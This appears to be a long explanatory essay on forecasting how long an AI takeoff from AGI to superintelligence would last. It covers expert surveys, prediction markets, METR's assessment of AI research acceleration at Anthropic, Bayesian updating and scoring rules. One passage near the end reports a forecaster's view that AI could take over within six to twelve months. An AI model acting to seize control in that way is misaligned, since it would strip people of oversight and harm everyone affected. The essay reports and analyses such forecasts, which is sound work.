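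Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in the 2025 journal version that they do not know why the task and occupation questions produced such different dates. Only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question also followed others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded people of obstacles. The gap was more than sixty years in all three rounds, so it is not a fluke of one sample. Because the two questions describe nearly the same event, it would be a mistake to treat the task date as the start of takeoff and the occupation date as its end, which would give a duration of 69 years.

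AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* merges the two sets of answers, changes some of the statistical methods, and gets a median of 2073. Reporting that figure is more honest than reporting 2047 alone, but it doesn't show which wording came closer to what respondents believe.

The survey also compared two ways of asking for a date. The result was 17 years when respondents named the number of years until human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing, but 34 when they gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. The questions about what follows human-level AI used only the second form, asking for the chances within two and thirty years. If the form of the question affected durations as much as dates, asking for a number of years would have cut the implied median duration from 20 years to about ten.

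### Who answers, and how they arrive at a number

Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The survey took about 15 minutes and covered many other subjects, so few respondents can have built a model before answering. In an *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace accepts that the answers are guesses and advises treating them as rough estimates. She still defends asking because every policy on AI already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and many informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. This is a good reason to run the survey, but a weaker reason to use its results in place of a model whose assumptions people can inspect.

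*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that AI experts also have no verifiable track record of predicting AGI. It adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

People who refuse to answer a survey may hold different views from those who respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Those three did not expect human-level AI later than the others overall, but three people are too few to show whether non-respondents hold different views.

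AI Impacts did much more to limit this problem. It paid respondents $50, kept the invitation vague and compared those who answered with those who didn't. About 15% of the people it contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates. These checks are reassuring about the answers critics had questioned most, which were those on dates and the risk of extinction. They are less reassuring about takeoff, because nobody knows whether people who expect a fast takeoff were more willing to respond.

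### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month or so. According to the institute, the panel's experts include 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors, and 76 people from the AI industry. The panel also has superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records on other questions.

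The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May of that year and reports no question about the time from AGI to superintelligence. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

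The panel's vote settles this question, so members are predicting how other members will vote. This avoids arguments about definitions, but the answers are easy to misreport. A member who expects 40% of the panel to vote for a scenario is not saying the scenario has a 40% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers found an error of this kind.

The update contains one indirect clue about takeoff. Experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. But their median answers imply only about a 20% chance (a quarter of 80%) that the panel will recognise AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians. Still, it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform the world before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which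 would make their forecast of the time from AGI to transformative AI negative.

In a pilot study that came closer to asking about speed, METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI achieved certain hypothetical results. This design ties each forecast to results that people might later observe, though the samples are too small to represent either group.

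Some older answers already look too cautious. In 2023, researchers estimated that AI would not have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until 2050. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%. Dating one milestone too late does not show that the same people are wrong about how long takeoff will last, but it is a reason to treat their older answers as a record of past opinion rather than as current forecasts.

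### Metaculus on the months to superintelligence

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), users predict the time from the first weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI.

| Date | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 12 months | 42 months | 142 months |
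| July 2025 | 8 months | 30 months | 120 months |
| October 2025 | 9 months | 33 months | 135 months |

By October 2025, Metaculus had predictions from 332 people on this question. Half of the community's probability lay between nine months and eleven years. In July, 12% lay beyond 50 years, the upper limit of the question's scale, so the forecast does not show how long the longest takeoffs might be.

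A similar Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), covers the time until a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions instead of acting in the world. Its median forecast was 19 months in February 2025 and 22 months that October. The difference between the forecasts for the two questions makes sense if forecasters expect AI to master answering questions before everything else.

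Both questions ask about the time from "weak" AGI, and Metaculus has a separate question about the first fully general system. The same forecasters would therefore probably give a shorter time from full AGI to superintelligence. The first question is open to predictions until 2150 and due to resolve in 2200, and the second is due to resolve in 2300. Users who expect to wait that long for a score have little reason to keep their predictions up to date.

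### Why subtracting medians fails

Subtracting one median date from another is as unreliable for a group's answers as for a single model's simulations. Suppose three people give these answers.

| | AGI | Superintelligence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Ben | 2035 | 2055 | 20 years |
| Chloe | 2050 | 2052 | 2 years |
| **Median** | **2035** | **2052** | **2 years** |

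Subtracting the median start date from the median end date gives 17 years, although two of the three expect takeoff to last two years or less. The median start date is Ben's and the median end date is Chloe's, so no one predicted both dates.

The error can also go the other way. If the three had answered 2028 to 2040, 2040 to 2041, and 2041 to 2055, subtracting the median start date from the median end date would give one year, but the median duration would be 12 years.

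Averages don't have this problem. In the table, the average dates are seven years and eight months apart, which is also the average duration. But a few extreme answers can dominate an average, and it is undefined if anyone answers "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2081, while the median was 2040. A better solution is to ask each person for the duration directly, or at least to subtract each person's dates before taking the median. Neither is possible afterwards if different people answered the two questions, as they did for tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys.

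### What a market price can mean

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 40 cents, observers usually conclude that traders give the event about a 40% chance. That conclusion assumes a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event happens.

A fast takeoff might break that assumption. Consider a contract that pays $1 if superintelligence arrives within six months of AGI. Let q be the chance that a trader gives this outcome, and v the value of a dollar after a fast takeoff, compared with its value otherwise. Buying the contract uses up cash that would have been worth v in one case and 1 in the other, so the most the trader should pay is

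price = qv / (qv + 1 − q).

| Trader's belief (q) | Value of a dollar after a fast takeoff (v) | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | The same | 40 cents |
| 40% | A quarter as much | 14 cents |
| 40% | Four times as much | 73 cents |
| 40% | Nothing | 0 |

Money might lose value if AI made most goods almost free, or if governments distributed them without using money. It might gain value if wages disappeared and only people with savings could buy land or computing power. If traders expected to die in a fast takeoff, a contract that pays out on one would be worthless to them, however likely they thought it was. A price of 14 cents could therefore come from traders who think a fast takeoff is unlikely, or from traders who think it is fairly likely but expect the winnings to be of little use to them.

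Traders can also sell a contract before anyone knows the outcome, so they may buy one because they expect others to become more worried about a fast takeoff, even if they doubt one will happen. The price then partly reflects what traders expect future opinion to be.

The website Manifold uses play money, which traders don't need for living expenses. This reduces the problem that money may be more useful in some futures than in others, but it also gives traders less reason to be careful. Manifold's market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* covers a jump from AGI to superintelligence and major social change within six months. At one point it showed 42% for "before 2030" and 76% for "after 2030 / never". At most one of these can happen, yet the two prices add up to 118%. Few people can have been paying attention, because anyone could have made a sure profit by betting against both.

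In another Manifold market, traders bet on whether six months or less will pass between the site's users declaring AGI and declaring superintelligence. Monthly polls that leave both terms almost undefined determine the result. The count starts in the first month when more users say that AGI exists than say it doesn't. The market therefore measures the time between two changes of opinion. That time could be short even if the technology advanced slowly, for instance if users resisted calling anything AGI until it was nearly superintelligent.

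### Comparing people with models

| Source | Interval | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Human-level AI to vastly better AI | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Weak AGI to superintelligence | Median 2.7 years, middle half from 0.8 to 11 |
| Davidson's own estimate, 2023 | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them | Median 3 years, middle 60% from 0.8 to 10 |
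| Lifland's own estimate, 2025 | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Median 2 years, 80th percentile 10 or more |

Metaculus users' forecasts have a similar median and spread to those of the people who build models. The surveyed researchers' answers imply a median several times as long, even though their interval starts at a more advanced AI than the others and so should be shorter, if anything.

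Forecasts of arrival dates have varied less when based on judgement than when based on models. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a review in which the medians of different models ran from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. The medians of the judgement-based forecasts they list ran only from 2031 to 2060, apart from the survey question about occupations. The researchers suggest that forecasters may have rejected the models' methods or paid more attention to recent progress. However, Karnofsky's judgement-based forecast is not fully independent, because he based it partly on two of the models in the same comparison.

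Metaculus users may also have read Davidson's report or *AI 2027*. If so, their errors will tend to go in the same direction, and adding more forecasters will help very little. If n people's errors all have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of c, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent people. The average of the 332 forecasters on Metaculus would be about as accurate as that of two independent forecasters if the correlation were 0.5, or ten if it were 0.1.

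Agreement among people who have read the same reports suggests that many of them looked for mistakes and found none large enough to change their minds, and that the forecast isn't just one author's eccentric view. But it doesn't show that their shared assumptions are right. If Davidson's estimate of the effective compute gap is too small, everyone who relied on it will expect too short a takeoff.

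The researchers' answers are probably more independent of these reports. Their medians for the first two years after human-level AI were the same in 2016 and 2022, before Davidson published his model, as in 2023. That makes their disagreement with the models more interesting, but most of them had given the subject little thought. A 20-year forecast from researchers who had worked through the models' assumptions would be much stronger evidence against a fast takeoff, especially if they could say which assumption they rejected.

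## Revising the forecast as AI research speeds up

Most forecasts of how long takeoff will last were made before anyone outside the AI companies had closely measured how much AI speeds up its own development. The most detailed measurement came in November 2026, and several forecasters changed their minds within days. The measurement covers the current speed of AI research, so forecasters still have to judge how well that predicts the later speed, on which the length of takeoff depends.

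### Whether the clock has started

Davidson defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If AI has already passed that mark, takeoff has begun, and its minimum length grows with each month it continues.

Revenue suggests that AI is still far from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. On Davidson's figures, even 1% of these tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at roughly $20 billion in late 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. A full year at that rate would bring it to about $160 billion, a third of the value of 1% of cognitive tasks. Todd notes that competition from open-source models probably keeps prices below what the work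 is worth. But even if the work were worth ten times its price, AI would be doing only about 3% of cognitive tasks.

However, Davidson's definition depends on what AI could take over, and revenue depends on what organisations have bought. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 comes closer to measuring ability. It estimates how much of each occupation the company's AI model, Claude, can perform, weighting each task by its importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeds at it. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database design, but it succeeded less often at tasks that take people longer. A successful conversation with Claude also doesn't show that an employer could do without the worker.

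Forecasters have no agreed way to track the percentage. Usage records and benchmarks don't show what organisations could automate if they tried, or whether the world has enough chips to do it. AI had probably not reached 20% by late 2026, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the point when AI could replace a leading company's coders, which has probably not been reached yet. In August 2026 the group still expected it to come later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's output was now limited by how fast people could review the code, which suggests that the company still needed its engineers.

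### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

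Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with a combined effort equal to about 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

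The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

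Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could explain the data as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that another likely cause is more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training. If so, some of the speed-up came from buying chips, and the feedback from AI to AI research is weaker than it looks.

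Outsiders can't settle how long takeoff will last, because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster most needs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take that largely on trust, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

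Anthropic had described its progress more cautiously in a public document in August, which said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The small difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it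 expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

METR's estimate also bears on whether AI can already automate 20% of cognitive tasks, the point at which takeoff begins on Davidson's definition. In 2023 he guessed that AI would be making AI progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by then. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, near the top of that range. The more likely explanation is that AI has automated AI research well ahead of other work, though it could also mean that takeoff has begun. AI research would be automated early because the work is digital, the results are often easy to check, and the people doing it build the AI.

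### Mixed evidence from elsewhere

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Davidson sometimes measures takeoff from the point where AI can automate 20% of AI research. By that measure, takeoff might be starting about now, though leading work under supervision is less than automating it.

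The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating Anthropic's chart as evidence of an intelligence explosion. The chart's highest level of automation, which he takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at 0%. He thinks that even when AI can do every task people know how to specify, people will still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. For example, AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers, and users have seen no clear improvement. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. METR's result partly addresses his objection because it measures how fast the models improve, not how many tasks AI does. But benchmark scores can also rise faster than the models' usefulness.

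In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

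Both statements can be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company could need a lot of this help just to keep its index rising at the old rate. The October report is better evidence on pace because it refers to a measurement. It also makes it less likely that Anthropic's doubling applies to AI in general in 2026.

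Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used public data from before most of the speedup in AI research. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A change of method in 2024 could produce that pattern without AI speeding up AI research, and the steeper line represents a faster but constant rate of progress.

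The fourth measure, from a programming test in which models have five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of older results for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where models are easier to train because computers can check their answers.

Newer scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are above the earlier trend. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that one release equaled about four months of progress at that rate. But companies release models at irregular intervals, so one jump is weak evidence of a faster trend.

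### Code, uplift and pace

Estimates of AI's effect on Anthropic's work range from 2-fold to 45-fold because they measure different things.

| What people measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2025 level |
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level |
| Boost to productivity, survey of 130 staff | 4-fold |
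| Boost from internal models, informal staff reports in autumn 2026 | About 12-fold |
| Pace of improvement in the models | About 2-fold |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the second from a securities filing that Infobae reported in October 2026. Code volume is the easiest of these to count but the least informative, because AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and engineers may ask for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, and that the true figure is probably somewhat below even the survey's fourfold estimate.

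AI usually speeds up a whole job less than it speeds up coding, because coding is only part of the work. If an engineer spends half the day coding and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the whole day's work gets done only 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the day's work would get done only twice as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran into it when code review became the bottleneck.

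Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, instead estimates the uplift from the quantity of code. If the half of the day not spent writing code were a strict bottleneck, engineers could at most double their output of useful code, however fast AI wrote it. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that AI also helps with the rest of the work, or that much of the extra code has little use. His colleagues disagree about which conclusion to draw.

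Surveys measure uplift more directly, but people judge it badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR later estimated a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it thinks is too low. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

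The AI Futures Project relies more on how fast survey answers are rising. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The project tracks the gain above 1, which went from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo argues that even if staff exaggerate, the trend is real unless they exaggerate more than they used to. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a different kind of average, so some of the increase may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo assumes a slower doubling time of five months and a current uplift of 2. Uplift would then reach 20, which he takes as the level needed to replace a company's coders, in about 21 months. If current uplift were instead 1.04, METR's lowest figure, reaching 20 would take more than three and a half years. The disagreement about uplift therefore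 changes the forecast start of takeoff by about two years.

The pace of improvement rises by less than uplift does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour when the chips stay the same. Tripling the pace of software progress then takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she puts the increase in labour at 4 to 9 times.

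She then raises the figure to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. That is close to the 12-fold boost that staff report. The agreement is encouraging, but it holds only if Tadepalli is wrong about experiments. If Anthropic had also doubled its computing power for experiments relative to the old trend, a 4.5-fold increase in labour would be enough.

Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate, because improvements keep getting harder to find. If uplift stopped rising at 10, progress would gradually slow again.

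### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also compares events with its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. For each measurable prediction, the forecasters calculate how fast events have moved relative to the scenario. If a measure takes 12 months to reach a given level in the scenario and 16 months in reality, the pace is 75%. In August 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions they included and how they combined them. AI that can replace a company's coders would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%.

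The forecasters also looked at predictions that are harder to quantify. The scenario correctly predicted that the best Chinese models would trail the leaders by about six months, but it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and the forecasters saw no sign of that. They thought their largest error was overestimating how prominent AI would become in one public opinion survey.

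In August, one important measure, AI's effect on research, was further behind the scenario than the others, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large the effect was when the scenario began. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly, using new information from inside a single company, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

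They revised their forecasts sharply. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the most aggressive, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now expected it in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything would arrive by the end of that year. Neither kind of AI existed when they wrote, so their forecast implies at least that much chance that the two would arrive within about a year of each other.

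Grading a scenario against events can test whether it describes the approach to takeoff correctly, but can't yet test its description of the takeoff. If another scenario matched *AI 2027* for the first eighteen months but then had research stall for lack of chips, both would have earned the same grade so far. A forecaster also can't assume that progress at 75% of the predicted pace means a one-year takeoff will last 16 months. The pace so far reflects people doing research with AI's help, while the pace during takeoff will depend on what happens when AI needs much less human help.

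### How far to move a forecast

Bayes' rule determines how much to revise a forecast. A forecaster converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if takeoff will be fast than if it will be slow. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, and then learns that AI progress at a leading company has doubled. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

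| Chance of this evidence if takeoff will be fast | Chance if it will be slow | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 10% | 5% | 2 | 46% |

The last row shows that surprise alone doesn't justify a large revision. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's result was unlikely on that view, but he should shift towards expecting a fast takeoff only to the extent that a fast takeoff would have made the result more likely.

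People who expect a slow takeoff also have good reason to predict early acceleration. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that AI would noticeably speed up research before it could do all of it. But someone who expects a single breakthrough to cause a sudden leap has little reason to expect acceleration beforehand, so METR's result counts against the most abrupt kind of fast takeoff. So a ratio nearer 1.2 than 2 seems more defensible if the only evidence is that progress has doubled.

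Doubts about the measurement reduce the ratio further. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the index would have shown a doubling whatever kind of takeoff is coming, perhaps because of how Anthropic tunes its models. The chances in the first row then become 72% and 51%, the ratio falls to 1.4, and the forecast rises only to 38%.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Treating METR's estimate, the staff surveys and Claude's share of research as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would give a combined ratio of 8 and raise the forecast from 30% to 77%. But all three describe the same company over much the same months and probably have the same causes, so their combined ratio should be much closer to 2.

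In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, because AI was already helping more, and improving faster, than he had realised. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. Such an explosion depends on whether better AI adds enough research effort to make improvement faster still while computing power stays fixed, and a doubling of the pace is only indirect evidence that it would.

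An earlier date for the automation of AI research can imply a longer takeoff. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to automate AI research in 2029 and reach superintelligence in 2031. If new evidence moves the first date to 2027 but doesn't change the second, the interval grows from two years to four. Tadepalli's objection to the AI Futures Project allows for this possibility. He says METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence to come late usually think something else will delay it, such as the need to collect data in other fields. METR's result gives them no reason to change their minds about that delay.

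Others revised their forecasts much further. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Christiano is best known for arguing that takeoff would be slow, but his definition of "slow" allowed for extremely rapid change once takeoff was under way, so the two views are consistent.

### Observations that would separate fast from slow

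The most useful test would be whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last when computing power for research stays constant. Doublings that took seven months, then five, then three and a half would strongly favour a fast takeoff, while doublings that took seven, eight and nine months would favour a slow one. Companies keep adding chips, so analysts would have to subtract the effect of the added chips, and for that they would need the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted.

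Comparing uplift with the pace of model improvement would also help. If staff reported that their uplift had risen from 10 to 40 while models still improved at twice the old rate, harder problems or scarce chips would be offsetting nearly all of AI's help. If the pace rose to four times the old rate with no extra growth in computing power, that would be much better evidence for a fast takeoff than METR's doubling.

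Comparisons between companies could test Tadepalli's explanation. If experiments are the main cause of the speed-up, the companies that most expanded their computing power for experiments should have accelerated most. If AI labour is the main cause, the companies where AI does the largest share of the research should have accelerated most. Google DeepMind's steady index would help with this test if the company also published how it divides its chips.

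The forecast also depends on whether work without checkable answers speeds up along with mathematics and programming. If it doesn't, AI could automate most of AI research and still take years to surpass people at everything else. That could also happen if people still have to connect tasks or approve them. Narayanan's view would look much weaker if a company stopped having people review its AI's research and found no more mistakes than before.

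Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks in the company's index, so those benchmarks can register little further improvement. Unless researchers build harder tests in time, they will have the least information about the speed of progress during the period when it is changing fastest.

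## Judging a forecast that has no outcome to check it against

New evidence can change a forecast of takeoff's length without making it a good forecast. Weather forecasters learn how good they are by comparing their forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody can do that for takeoff until it ends, so anyone deciding which forecaster to trust has to rely on substitutes. Some substitutes test part of the forecast against events, while others only compare forecasters with one another.

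### How a scoring rule works

A scoring rule awards points based on the probability a forecaster stated and what then happened. A badly chosen rule encourages exaggeration. Suppose the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, and a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Saying 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, but saying 100% earns 0.70.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) builds on the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability given to the actual outcome. The best possible score is zero, and all others are negative.

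| Stated chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average score for someone who believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

The Brier score, another proper rule, is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

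Both formulas require an outcome, though in theory a chance of observing one is enough. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule stays proper if the organiser checks only some forecasts. A 10% chance of a check makes every expected score a tenth as large, so the same forecast still has the best expected score.

This no longer works if the chance of a check depends on the outcome. Lehmann's example is someone who estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt and can collect a reward only if it survives. Their best answer is zero, whatever they believe. Takeoff could create a milder version of this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 40% chance, and expects to receive a score after half of fast takeoffs and nine-tenths of slow ones. Under the logarithmic rule, their best answer is

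(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 27%.

Delay also weakens the incentive. A $100 prize due in 30 years is worth $23 today to someone who discounts the future at 5% a year.

### Whether an unsettled claim can have a probability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective school of probability, would have raised a more basic objection. He held that probabilities are people's degrees of expectation, and that only verifiable events have probabilities. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he saw probabilities as tools for managing uncertainty and thought an expectation about something unverifiable was useless for that purpose.

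De Finetti's argument depends on what makes a set of probabilities coherent. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a takeoff of less than three years and also a 60% chance to a longer one. Their two Brier penalties add up to 0.52 whichever happens, whereas 50% for each would give a total of 0.50. The first pair is incoherent because another pair has a lower total penalty in every case. But if nobody ever finds out how long takeoff lasted, neither pair receives a penalty, so 60% and 60% does no worse than 50% and 50%. Bets have the same problem, since nobody can lose money on a bet that is never settled. De Finetti concluded that coherence, and therefore probability, has no meaning for claims that can never be checked.

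The philosopher James Joyce draws a different conclusion from similar arithmetic. He treats a degree of belief as an estimate of whether a claim is true, so the penalty measures the belief's distance from the truth, even if nobody ever learns what the truth is. Other philosophers treat coherence as a kind of consistency, and people can contradict themselves even about things nobody will ever observe, such as the number of stars in an unseen galaxy. Berkovitz sides with de Finetti and argues that Joyce's argument does not need his notion of accuracy.

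The two sides differ less than they seem to on most takeoff forecasts. De Finetti was pragmatic about what counts as verifiable and allowed for highly idealised cases. The length of an actual takeoff between stated end points would probably count as verifiable, because someone could measure it afterwards. How long a takeoff would have lasted without a government slowdown is a much harder case.

Neither side has to accept every coherent forecast. Critics such as the philosopher Alan Hájek complain that de Finetti's theory permits beliefs that most people would call crazy, as long as they are coherent. Berkovitz replies that de Finetti also required people to reason rigorously from all the information they had. On either view, a forecaster who ignores the evidence on algorithmic progress can be criticized.

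### How little one outcome would reveal

De Finetti also held that no result can refute a probabilistic theory, because even an unlikely result is possible if the theory allows it. One finished takeoff would be too little evidence to test a forecaster's percentages, especially if the forecaster spread the probability widely across possible durations.

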